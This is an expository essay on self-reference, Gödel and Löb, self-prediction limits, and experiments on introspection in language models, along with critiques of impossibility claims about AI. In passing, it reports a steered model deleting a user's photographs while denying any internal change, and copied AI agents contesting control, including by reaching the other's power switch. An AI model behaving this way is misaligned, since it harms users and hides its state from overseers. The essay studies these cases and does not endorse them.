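A program can do more with its text than print it. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 covers any program f that takes two inputs, a program text and an ordinary input x. For every such f there is a program e that, on any input x, does what f does with e's own text and x. The proof constructs e:

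1. For any program text p, let D(p) be the text of a program that, on input x, runs p with the two inputs p and x. Producing D(p) from p is a simple editing job, so a program can do it.
2. Let g be the program that, on inputs p and x, works out D(p) and then runs f on D(p) and x.
3. Let e be D(g).

By step 1, e on input x runs g with the inputs g and x. By step 2, this run computes D(g), which is e, and then runs f on e and x. So a programmer can include "get this program's own source code" as a step in any program. In the halting proof, the program q had to be given its own text as input, but with Kleene's theorem q can obtain the text itself.

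The picture of an endless nest of copies comes from cases like a perfect map of England drawn on English ground, which the philosopher Josiah Royce discussed around 1900. The map has to show itself, including the smaller map on it, and so on, because every part of the country needs its own spot on the map. The quine avoids this regress by using one stored text, the template, in two ways. The template describes the commands, and the commands copy the template, so nothing needs to describe it. John von Neumann used the same trick in the 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. Cells also use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

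Brcic and Yampolskiy use the nest picture to support their proposition that a process cannot be aware of itself. They define awareness of something as observing it and modelling it predictively. If a process were aware of itself, they argue, that awareness would be part of the process, so the process would have to be aware of the awareness too, and so on, which would need infinite resources. But the regress starts only if each level needs its own model. A program that fetches its text, prints it and adds "and then this program stops" has a correct description of the whole process, including the part that does the describing.

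Brcic and Yampolskiy could reply that awareness requires watching the process as it runs. That makes the regress more serious, because a monitor that records each of its own steps must take further steps to write each record, so it never catches up. But this rules out only a complete running record, and a process could still monitor most of what it does. They then state a theorem that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of, and give what they call a proof sketch. The conclusion is very likely true of any real agent, simply because monitoring uses resources.

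### Predicting what one will do

You can have a program's text without knowing what it will do. Suppose a program fetches its own text, runs it to see what it prints, and then prints something else. It never prints anything, because the copy it runs starts by running another copy. Here the nesting really is endless, since each simulation takes computing steps of its own.

The basic limit on prediction is that no predictor can be right about an agent that learns the prediction and then does the opposite. Suppose an agent will either raise its hand at noon or not, and at eleven a predictor gives the agent its verdict. If the verdict is "raise", the agent keeps its hand down, and if it is "not raise", the agent raises its hand. The prediction is wrong either way, whatever the predictor's speed, memory or method. The same proof applies when the predictor is part of the agent, so an agent that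 consults its self-predictions in order to defy them cannot predict itself.

The result depends on three conditions: the agent receives the verdict before acting, can do either thing, and does the opposite of what was predicted. If the predictor keeps its verdict in a sealed envelope until one o'clock, the proof doesn't rule out its being right every time. A company that predicts how its AI model will behave in a test likewise has no need to show the model the prediction. Secrecy doesn't help a universal halting-checker, though, because it has to be right about programs that contain a copy of the checker.

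An agent that reacts to predictions may still be predictable if it doesn't always defy them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and independently Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed this for public forecasts. Suppose that publishing a forecast of x per cent for a candidate makes some supporters stay at home, so that the candidate gets 60 − 0.2x per cent. A forecast of 60 then produces a result of 48, but a forecast of 50 produces exactly 50. A correct forecast exists whenever the result changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The hand-raising agent can only raise its hand or not, so it has no such middle option.

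The limit applies to people too. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world of classical mechanics, no predicting machine can predict all of its own future states. In 1960 the brain researcher Donald MacKay imagined an observer who has a complete account of a person's brain and uses it to predict the person's next choice. If the observer tells the person the prediction and the person believes it, the person's brain changes and the account is out of date. If the observer keeps quiet, the prediction can be perfectly accurate.

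An exact copy of a deterministic program predicts it very well, since the copy does the same thing when given the same input. But Brcic and Yampolskiy consider a self-interested agent, whose reward depends only on information inside its own body, that is copied by accident. Their theorem is that neither copy can then perfectly control the other. They argue that both want the same scarce resource for themselves and neither has a better claim to be the original.

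That is an argument about conflicting interests, and it would work for two strangers with the same desires. It also doesn't establish an impossibility, because the proof allows one copy to gain control in certain scenarios, for example if it wakes up next to the other's power switch. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the copies could be aligned if their rewards took all the copies into account. The argument does show that shared code doesn't guarantee cooperation. That matters to people who run many copies of an AI model, but it isn't a limit on self-knowledge.

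### Observers inside the system they observe

Some theorems give physical versions of these limits, with exact conditions. In 1995 Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. Suppose the system consists of an instrument with ten switches and one more switch outside it. The system has 2,048 possible states, but the instrument records its measurement in its own state, which has only 1,024 possibilities. At least two states of the system therefore get the same record.

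Breuer's proof also works for systems with infinitely many states, because it doesn't rely on counting. It requires that at least two states of the whole system agree on everything inside the instrument, and that a record describing the whole system correctly describe the instrument as it is while holding that record. Two states that agree on the instrument then always get the same record, so the instrument can't tell them apart. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems. The instrument can still record the outside switch, or any other chosen feature that fits, and the limit doesn't apply to an observer outside the system. Quines don't contradict the theorem, since a program's text stays fixed while its momentary state changes.

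David Wolpert's theorems of 2008 are more abstract. An inference device, in his sense, is anything that people can set up to answer a yes-or-no question, whether by predicting, remembering or observing. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup makes the device answer correctly whether the quantity has that value. The answer has to be correct in every possible history of the universe that is compatible with the setup. Wolpert proved that:

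- No device infers its own answer. One of the questions would amount to "Is your answer to this question no?", and both answers to that are wrong.
- Two devices cannot infer each other's answers, provided that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Set up device A to answer "Is B's answer yes?" and device B to answer "Is A's answer no?". If both are right, A and B must give the same answer and also opposite answers.

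These theorems hold whatever the laws of physics are. But they concern devices that are never wrong, and each shows only that there is something a given device cannot infer, though another device may be able to. Brcic and Yampolskiy note in their survey that the limits are much less strict when the inferences are uncertain, as in Wolpert's later probabilistic version.

### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

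In 1955 Martin Löb strengthened Gödel's second theorem. Let F be a theory that meets the conditions of that theorem, and let S be any sentence in its language. Löb proved that if F proves "if F proves S, then S", F already proves S. So F can vouch for its own proof of a sentence only when it can prove the sentence anyway. The proof uses Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose that F proves "if F proves S, then S".
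2. Add the negation of S to F as an axiom, and call the result F*. Then F* proves that F does not prove S.
3. F* is inconsistent only if F proves S, and F* can prove this fact too. So F* proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, F* must be inconsistent. Therefore, F proves S.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff derived a problem from this for AI systems that build their own successors. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent "tiles" if it produces further agents like itself, and that the difficulty arises when all of them share the same axioms and trust each other only on the basis of formal proof. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a theory T, that the action serves its goal, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor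 will meet situations the agent can't foresee. It therefore needs a general argument that the successor will act only if T proves that the action serves the goal, and that whatever T proves of this kind is true.

Löb's theorem blocks the last step. If T proved, for every action, "if T proves that this action serves the goal, then it does", T would prove that every action serves the goal, including disastrous ones. So if T is consistent, the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even a safe one. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

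Here the formal result really does transfer to the machine, because the machine is by definition an agent that acts on proofs in a fixed theory. The modelling assumption is the weak point if anybody applies it to present AI systems, since companies replace one model with the next after testing it, without demanding a proof. For agents that do rely on proofs, researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle:

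- The successor can use a weaker theory whose soundness T proves. This works, but each generation is weaker than the one before, so a chain of this kind eventually runs out.
- Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested a theory with a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Roughly, the theory trusts its own proofs after κ has been replaced by κ − 1. Every generation can then use the same axioms, at the price of a weaker guarantee.
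- The agent can rely on probabilities instead of proofs. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future probabilities. Löb's theorem limits what a theory proves, not how confident an agent may reasonably be.
- Designers can keep part of the system fixed. A commenter on the post *Seeking Collaborators* accepts that the obstacle matters for an AI that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence. For less ambitious aims, the commenter would prefer research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, with the rest free to become very capable.

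People can also supply the missing assumption from outside, as in the proof about the Lean checker con-leche.

### Can people know their own reliability?

Fano and Graziani (2011), in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge*, apply similar reasoning to people. They start from a 1951 lecture in which Gödel considered the possibility that a finite rule produces every axiom people find evident. He held that people could then see that each axiom is true, one at a time, but could never know with mathematical certainty that the rule produces only truths. If they knew this, they would know that the resulting theory is consistent. But the theory cannot prove its own consistency, and by assumption it captures everything that people can prove. Gödel allowed that people might still know with "empirical certainty" that the rule produces only truths.

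Real mathematicians prove only finitely many theorems, and many algorithms could produce any finite list of theorems. Fano and Graziani therefore consider what ideal mathematicians could prove with unlimited time. They conclude that either no machine captures this ability or nobody can know with absolute certainty which machine does. They describe the conclusion as "more anthropological, than scientific", and write that nothing prevents people from building computational models of more and more intelligent behaviour.

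Their title suggests a much broader result than this. The gap in self-knowledge is that we cannot be mathematically certain that our own idealised arithmetic is sound. People have almost no mathematical certainty about themselves anyway, and the argument does not affect whether they can know their motives, predict their choices or notice their moods. Gaifman (2000), in *What Godel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, similarly concludes that if a computer simulates all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot fully grasp how it works. That holds if "fully grasp" includes being certain that the program never proves a falsehood, but people could still read the program and explain every step it takes.

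The formal version of Fano and Graziani's argument also has a gap, because its assumptions lead to a contradiction. It assumes that some formula of arithmetic describes the set of statements people can prove. It also gives people the principles that everything in the set is true and that everything they prove from their principles belongs to the set. By the Diagonalization Lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to "G is not in the set". If G were in the set, it would be true, so it would not be in the set. Therefore, G is not in the set, which proves G. But then G belongs to the set.

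Fano and Graziani think the contradiction can be avoided only by denying that a machine generates the set or denying that people know which machine it is. Giving up one of the two principles would also avoid it, because the derivation never uses a machine. Any formula of arithmetic that people knew to describe the set would lead to the same contradiction. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further and holds that paradoxes of this kind show that our concept of mathematical knowledge is "subtly inconsistent", and that serious philosophical arguments therefore can't rest on it.

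Logicians have studied which kinds of self-knowledge are compatible. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a machine can consistently know that it is a machine without knowing which one. In 2014 Samuel Alexander constructed a machine that knows its own code but does not know that everything it knows is true. *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, by Aldini, Fano and Graziani, discusses this research. Using "self-knowledge" for both knowing one's code and knowing one's reliability hides the conflict between them in these systems.

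### Introspection in language models

None of these theorems determines how much a language model can report about its own processing. Researchers have to measure that by experiment, and they have run many such experiments since 2025.

Researchers who test AI models for self-knowledge look for what philosophers call privileged access. You have privileged access to your own hunger because you can know you are hungry without observing your behaviour, while other people have to infer it. Some apparent cases of self-knowledge fail this test. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, but a different model given the same prompt and text could infer the temperature equally well.

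*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results on self-prediction. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it. But when Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models about their knowledge of language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

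Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced the best-known experiment, which Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes in full. It manipulates a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes text:

1. Record the activations when the prompt is "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
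2. Explain to the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the bread pattern to the activations while the model processes the question and writes its answer.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. Requiring the claim to come first excludes cases where the model infers the concept from its own writing, such as repeated mentions of bread. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the patterns before unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not make the models answer "yes" more often. In one failed trial with the word "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The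 ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, later examined what the successes consist of by repeating the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably detecting what. The detections also need careful interpretation, because at one setting Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands.

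Training also affects whether a model can detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models fresh from pretraining claim an injection about as often when there is none as when there is one. In the OLMo model family, the ability to tell the difference appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training can also hide this ability. When researchers removed Gemma's internal direction responsible for refusals, its detection rate at one setting rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

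*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether such reports are about activations at all. It added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often labelled these trials as injections, and still failed to tell the two apart when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt. This is consistent with a general sensitivity to anything odd. The paper also points out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passed a threshold. Such a rule would detect injections reliably without representing its own state in any interesting sense.

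Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, count anomaly detection as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely translate it into words. They injected a pattern representing a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing, but the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well. One small group of network components influenced whether a model reported a position, and another influenced which position it reported. Redirecting the second group's attention to a different position usually changed the model's answer to that position.

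Locating a change may be easy, however. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal representation of one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to find which one from the activations. Very early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the model reached 89.6%, but only 37.7% if the change was made six layers later. The classifier also beat chance on untrained networks with random weights. A correct report therefore requires only an easily read trace, and doesn't necessarily show that the model can inspect its processing in general.

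The opposite case is a state that affects a model's behaviour but that the model doesn't report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected Qwen2.5-32B with a direction that earlier researchers had linked to pain. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when the injected direction was for sadness. It named pain in none of 2,880 trials with an injection, although a classifier could tell pain from sadness in its activations almost perfectly.

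"Pain" may be a poor name for this state, since the injection made models write words like "guilty" and "worthless" and never words for physical pain. But without extra training, Qwen2.5-32B denied any change at all, not just pain, in all 17,640 reports. Such denials aren't inevitable. After some extra training, two smaller models reported the injected state correctly on every new task, although the skill carried over poorly to states outside the training set.

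*Latent Introspection* (2026) separates four things that such experiments can show: a bias towards words related to the concept, a sense that something is unusual, a report of the injected concept, and a process that represents the model's own state as such. Its results support the third and do not require the fourth. In *LLM Introspection* (2026), Shiller reran many of the experiments on a wide range of models, calls the results "fairly messy", and thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. The most promising candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't examine directly, so Shiller says researchers with access need to show that those models are different.

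## Turning an analogy into a proof, or finding that it cannot be done

Papers on the limits of AI often describe a difficulty as "Gödelian" or compare it to the halting problem. We can test whether the comparison supports an impossibility claim by looking for the parts of a diagonal argument in the machine. If they are all there, the comparison becomes a proof. If one is missing, the comparison doesn't show that anything is impossible, though it may still suggest a question worth studying.

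### The parts of a diagonal argument

The mathematician F. William Lawvere proved a single theorem that covers the strikingly similar arguments of Georg Cantor, Bertrand Russell, Gödel and Alfred Tarski. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (1969, reprinted in 2006) states it in the language of category theory, an abstract theory of mathematical structures. According to nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, Lawvere later told an interviewer that the paper had "demystified" Gödel's theorem by deriving it from "some very simple algebra". Noson Yanofsky's *Universal approach to self-referential paradoxes, incompleteness and fixed points* (2003) restates the scheme in a few lines for ordinary sets and functions.

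Picture a table with a column for each candidate s and a row for each input t. The entry f(t, s) is the verdict that s gives on t. The candidates also serve as inputs, so each has a row as well as a column. Let a be a "twist", a function that turns every verdict into a different one. Now define a new function g by going down the diagonal and twisting each entry:

g(t) = a(f(t, t))

No column of the table equals g. If the column of some candidate s did, g(t) would equal f(t, s) for every t, so g(s) would equal f(s, s). But g(s) is a(f(s, s)) by definition, so the twist would leave the verdict f(s, s) unchanged. This is impossible because the twist has no fixed point, meaning a value that a function leaves unchanged.

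This shows only that g is missing from the table. To prove a limit on machines, we also need to show that g would have to be in the table if the machine did what people hoped.

For the halting problem, the candidates and inputs are both programs. The entry for s and t records whether s halts or loops on the text of t, and the twist swaps "halts" and "loops". No program's column equals g. But a correct halting-checker would let anyone write the contrary program q, whose column is g, so no such checker exists.

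For Gödel's first theorem, the candidates are formulas with a gap for a number, such as "x is even". The entry for s and t records whether the theory F proves s with t's code number in the gap, and the twist swaps "provable" and "not provable". No formula's column equals g. The language of F contains the formula "F does not prove the formula with code number x when x fills its gap". If F were both sound and complete, it would prove exactly the true instances of this formula, and the formula's column would be g. So F cannot be both. The column and g must differ at the formula's own code number, and that instance of the formula is a Gödel sentence.

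By the same scheme, if g does appear as a column, the twist must have a fixed point. This gives the Diagonalization Lemma. Let the entries be sentences, and let the twist turn each sentence into "A holds of this sentence's code number". The language of F can express g, so g is a column. Its diagonal entry is a sentence D that F proves equivalent to "A holds of D's code number".

Anybody who says that some limit on a machine is like Gödel's theorem should therefore be able to answer three questions:

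- What is the table? The claimant has to name the candidates and show that each can receive every candidate as an input.
- What is the twist, and does it change every verdict? Simon's published election forecast fails here, because the twist leaves a forecast of 50 per cent unchanged.
- Why must the machine handle the twisted case? The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues about containing a superintelligence fails here, because nothing they assume makes the superintelligence harm people exactly when a simulated program stops.

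### A comparison that becomes a theorem

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, published in its final form in 2026, answer all three. They consider an AI system that receives an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know". They use three definitions:

- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes. If it makes random choices, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be right.
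- A group of people *trust* the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, on tests or on a mixture, and it may be mistaken.
- The system has *human-level reasoning* if, for every instance to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has a nonzero chance of solving the instance too.

The theorem is that no accurate and trusted system has human-level reasoning. The main task is to determine whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. The system, A, can output "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know".

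Panigrahy and Sharan first sketch the proof for a system that always stops and makes no random choices. They define a program called `Gödel_program`:

1. Run A on the text of `Gödel_program`. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own text.)
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop for ever.
3. Otherwise, return 0.

Suppose that A is accurate. If A output "well-behaved", the program would loop and the answer would be wrong, so A gives some other output. The program then reaches line 3 and stops, which makes it well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would also be wrong, so A must output "don't know". Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this reasoning to conclude that the program stops, and so solve an instance that A can't.

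The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes fail to stop. Here `Gödel_program` takes a program P and a trace T, which is supposed to be a step-by-step record of A running on P. If T is a valid record that ends with the verdict "well-behaved", and P accepts inputs of this kind, `Gödel_program` runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the word "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise it stops. Panigrahy and Sharan then prove two lemmas.

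The first is that if A is accurate, `Gödel_program` is well-behaved. Checking a finite record always ends, so only running P could keep the program from stopping. It runs P only if A has declared P well-behaved, and since A is accurate, P will stop.

The second is that A can never output "well-behaved" for `Gödel_program`. Suppose it could, and let T be a record of such a run. When `Gödel_program` is given its own text and T as inputs, the record is valid, so the program runs itself on the same two inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. Its output would then equal "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible.

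The proof of the second lemma needs the system to be accurate, but the lemma as worded omits this condition. A system that classifies every program as well-behaved will classify `Gödel_program` that way too. The program then calls itself forever and has no output, so the system is wrong but there is no contradiction. This doesn't affect the theorem, which is about accurate systems.

All the parts of a diagonal argument are present. Programs are both candidates and inputs, and adding "Not" changes every output. `Gödel_program` is also an ordinary program, so a system that verifies programs has to handle it.

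### The version with a time limit

Undecidability results give little information about what a system can do in an hour, so it is more informative to consider whether a program stops within T steps. Panigrahy and Sharan build a program that asks A whether the program itself will stop within T steps. The program stops if A outputs "does not halt in time", and otherwise never stops.

An accurate A can't output "halts in time", because the program would then never stop. If A outputs "does not halt in time" after T′ steps, the program stops after T′ + c steps, where c is the small, constant number of steps the program takes outside A. If T′ is at most T − c, the program stops within the limit and A is wrong. So if A is accurate and runs for at most T − c steps, it must output "don't know". A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program doesn't stop within T steps, and the proof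 is the same length whether T is a thousand or a trillion.

A system that takes slightly longer than T steps can give the correct answer, because the program then stops too late to make that answer wrong. Halting-checkers that work against a deadline face the same speed limit, but this version also shows that an accurate system can need nearly as long as it takes to run the program, even when a short proof exists.

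The same construction gives limits for other tasks. A program's successive states form a graph, so deciding whether the program stops within T steps means deciding whether one point of the graph can be reached from another. Without a time limit, deciding whether the program stops is a planning problem whose goal is a halting state. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the theorem to every property that Rice's theorem covers, such as never entering a "harmful" state, provided that A always stops and that running A doesn't itself give a program the property.

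Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a weaker condition that they call calibration. If a system A outputs "halts" for some program with a probability p above zero, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. For any such A that always stops, some program halts with a probability of at least 0.99, yet A always abstains on it. This condition is still fairly strict because it must hold for every single program. Calibration is usually judged over many forecasts together. For example, we call a weather forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance.

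### Who can use the premise

Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that an accurate system can't solve certain instances that people who trust it can solve. They reject reading the theorem as showing that people can do something no machine can, and distinguish their result from the arguments of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that human minds surpass all machines.

The people's only advantage is the premise "A is accurate". A proof checker could confirm the rest of the proof, which shows that if A is accurate, `Gödel_program` is well-behaved. A second machine can therefore use the premise as well as a person can. Let B be a machine that outputs "well-behaved" for this program and otherwise does whatever A does. If A is accurate, so is B, and B solves the instance that A can't.

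Panigrahy and Sharan discuss a machine like B when they reply to the objection that engineers could improve A. Engineers could train a new version, A′, to solve A's `Gödel_program`, but A′ would have a `Gödel_program` of its own. That is correct, but it doesn't mean that some instance defeats every machine. The theorem separates A from whoever trusts A, whether that is a person or another machine.

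A can't use the premise that it is accurate. If A inferred from this premise that `Gödel_program` is well-behaved and output that answer, `Gödel_program` would loop and the premise would be false. This is closely related to the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

The definition of human-level reasoning also has the odd consequence that A's status can depend on whether anyone trusts it. If nobody trusts A, the theorem gives no reason to deny that A has human-level reasoning. If one person comes to trust A, and A is accurate, then A lacks human-level reasoning, although nothing about A has changed. And if that person's trust rests on tests, their "provably correct solution" is a proof from an unproved assumption. We could also require a proof of A's accuracy, but then a second machine could check that proof too.

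Panigrahy and Sharan reply to two further objections. They accept that their instances are worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, but they think it's important to know the limits of a technology that attracts so much money. They also accept that human reasoning is error-prone, but say they aren't claiming it is better in general.

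Their instances look artificial. In the simplest version, the program contains all of A, so if A is a language model that can read only a million word fragments and its own description is longer than that, it can't read the whole program. A short program could instead call the model over a network, and Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such self-referential calls may not be implausible for general-purpose systems.

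The paper's current title replaces the first version's "Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence" with "Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning", which fits the theorem much better. A system could make no false claims about programs and still help somebody build a weapon, or it could occasionally misjudge a program and be harmless. Readers of the old title could easily have concluded that mathematics rules out safe AI, which the theorem doesn't show.

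### A comparison with a missing step

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's theorem with chaos theory to argue that no agent can, in general, determine how far ahead it can predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, the Lyapunov exponent. If a predictor starts with an error ε and can tolerate an error δ, its predictions fail after at most

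T(ε) = (1/λ) log(δ / Cε)

steps, where C is a constant. For example, suppose that errors double at each step, C is 1, the starting error is one millionth and the tolerance is a quarter. The formula gives about 17.9, so the predictions are good for 17 steps.

Ganguly's main proposition is that a consistent reasoning system can't compute the horizon of its own predictor for arbitrary chaotic environments. The proof sketch compares this to the halting problem, on the ground that the reasoner would have to simulate the environment to arbitrary lengths. But the formula limits how far the reasoner has to look, which in the example is no further than step 18. The halting problem is hard because it has no such limit.

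The next part of the sketch, on Gödel, concerns the statement that the predictor stays accurate for every starting state and every time. This is a Π⁰₁ statement, meaning it has the form "for every number n, n has a certain property", where a machine can check the property for each n. The unprovable consistency statement in Gödel's second theorem has this form too.

But having the same form as an unprovable statement doesn't make a statement unprovable. "For every number n, n + 0 = n" is also Π⁰₁, and it's an axiom of Robinson arithmetic. The same can be true of statements about predictors. Suppose an environment doubles a fraction at each step and drops the whole part, and a predictor does the same calculation with exact fractions. The prediction is right at the start, and if it is right at one step, it is right at the next, so it is always right. This proves a statement of exactly the form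 Ganguly discusses, about a chaotic environment. If the predictor starts with an error, Ganguly's inequality for the growth of errors makes the statement false, and a short calculation refutes it.

Ganguly argues that because there are infinitely many possible agents, the statement must be true and unprovable for at least one of them, though not necessarily for all. Having infinitely many agents doesn't guarantee this, just as the infinitely many even numbers don't include an odd one. A proof has to exhibit such an agent.

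It is possible to do so. Choose a Turing machine M, and let the state of the environment consist of a counter n and a fraction y. At each step the counter goes up by one and y doubles, dropping the whole part. There is one exception: if M halts at exactly step n, the environment also adds a half to y. The predictor ignores M and starts with an error of one millionth in y. (Measure the error around a circle, so that 0.99 is close to 0.01.)

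If M never halts, the predictor's error stays within a quarter for 17 steps from every starting state. If M halts at step n, a predictor that starts with the counter at n is wrong by about a half after one step. So a program that computed this predictor's horizon for every environment of this kind would solve the halting problem. This proves the proposition for one simple predictor.

The Gödel part of the analogy also holds. Let M be a machine that searches for a contradiction in the reasoner's own axioms. If the reasoner is consistent and its theory meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem, then "the horizon is 17 steps" is true, but the reasoner can't prove it, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency.

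The repaired argument supports a much weaker conclusion than the paper draws. It shows that no single program finds the horizon in every environment, and that a reasoner can't find it in one environment designed around its own axioms. The construction also works without the doubling, so the result doesn't depend on chaos. The argument has no bearing on whether an agent can work out how far ahead it can predict the weather. Ganguly describes the application to language models as illustrative rather than empirical, and suggests that the result may help explain why long chains of reasoning "inevitably degrade", but nothing in the proof connects the result to that degradation.

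### A blind spot that a system can describe

Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, makes the bolder claim that every consistent and sufficiently expressive "finite syntactic system" has at least one theorem that it can't produce by itself, the one that describes its own blind spots. Such a system has a finite stock of symbols, some starting expressions and a finite list of rules for rewriting them. Buono applies the result to firewalls, legal systems, economic models and AI.

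One of Buono's examples has two rules for addition, in which s(x) stands for the number after x:

- 0 + x becomes x.
- s(x) + y becomes s(x + y).

An expression is "frozen" if no rule can change it. Buono argues that the system can't derive the statement "there is a frozen expression", because each rule works on expressions, while this statement is about the whole list of rules.

But it's easy to check that a frozen expression exists. Both rules apply only to sums, so neither can change a plain 0. Gödel's coding turns rules and expressions into numbers, and a theory with enough arithmetic proves the result of any finite calculation with them, including this one. By "sufficiently expressive" Buono means that the system can encode its own elements and formulate statements about derivability. A system that meets this condition can therefore derive the statement that Buono says is out of reach.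 (A system with only the two addition rules can't, but it doesn't meet the condition.)

The statement about frozen expressions also lacks the twist that a diagonal argument needs, so no such argument shows that it is unprovable. Buono obtains self-reference separately, using the Diagonalization Lemma to form a sentence that asserts its own underivability. The standard proof works for that kind of sentence, and Buono notes that this route is available. The result is then Gödel's first theorem, and the blind spots add nothing to it.

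Buono also claims, wrongly, that a program can decide whether the system derives a given statement by listing all derivations. Listing them will eventually produce a derivation if there is one, but it never shows that there is none. If derivability were decidable, a sufficiently expressive system could prove of each underivable statement that it is underivable. It would then prove its own Gödel sentence, which contradicts the theorem Buono is trying to prove.

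Elsewhere Buono argues that a finite system can't contain a representation of itself, because this would create an infinite hierarchy of levels. Quines, programs that print their own text, show that this is wrong.

Buono also tries to rule out counterexamples in advance. One theorem is that no finite syntactic system can refute the main theorem, but its proof assumes the main theorem, so it gives doubters no reason to change their minds. If an AI model's output describes its own limitations, Buono treats the description as "extrinsically communicated" by people rather than derived by the system. Under that rule, no output from an AI model could count against the claim.

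The appendix on language models is more cautious. It states that practical language models probably don't meet the expressiveness condition, so it applies the theorem to a model combined with a proof checker such as Lean's. That conclusion is partly right, since Lean's logic, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove some statements. But this limit comes from the logic and would be the same if people wrote all the proofs.

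### When the comparison is only a comparison

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) handles the comparison with Gödel better. A language model hallucinates when it produces false or unsupported content. Karpowicz treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each competing to influence the answer. When the parts contest a fact that they all hold, no way of combining their reports can at once report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, keep every relevant part contributing, and give the best available answer.

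The proofs use a theorem about auctions and an inequality about averages, with no self-reference. Karpowicz states the conditions under which each result holds, and stresses that no result shows an answer must be false, since a model can be overconfident and right. The paper compares the results with Gödel's theorem and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but describes these comparisons as speculation to inspire future work, "not as premises or consequences of the formal theorems". A reader who finds the comparisons unconvincing can ignore them and ask whether the parts of a real model behave like bidders.

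Karpowicz contrasts this with a 2024 paper by Sourav Banerjee and colleagues. By his account, they used Gödel's theorem to argue that a language model can't verify its responses because its training data are incomplete. But training data are incomplete only in the everyday sense that a finite collection of text leaves out many facts. We don't need Gödel's theorem to know that, and the theorem doesn't show what follows from it.

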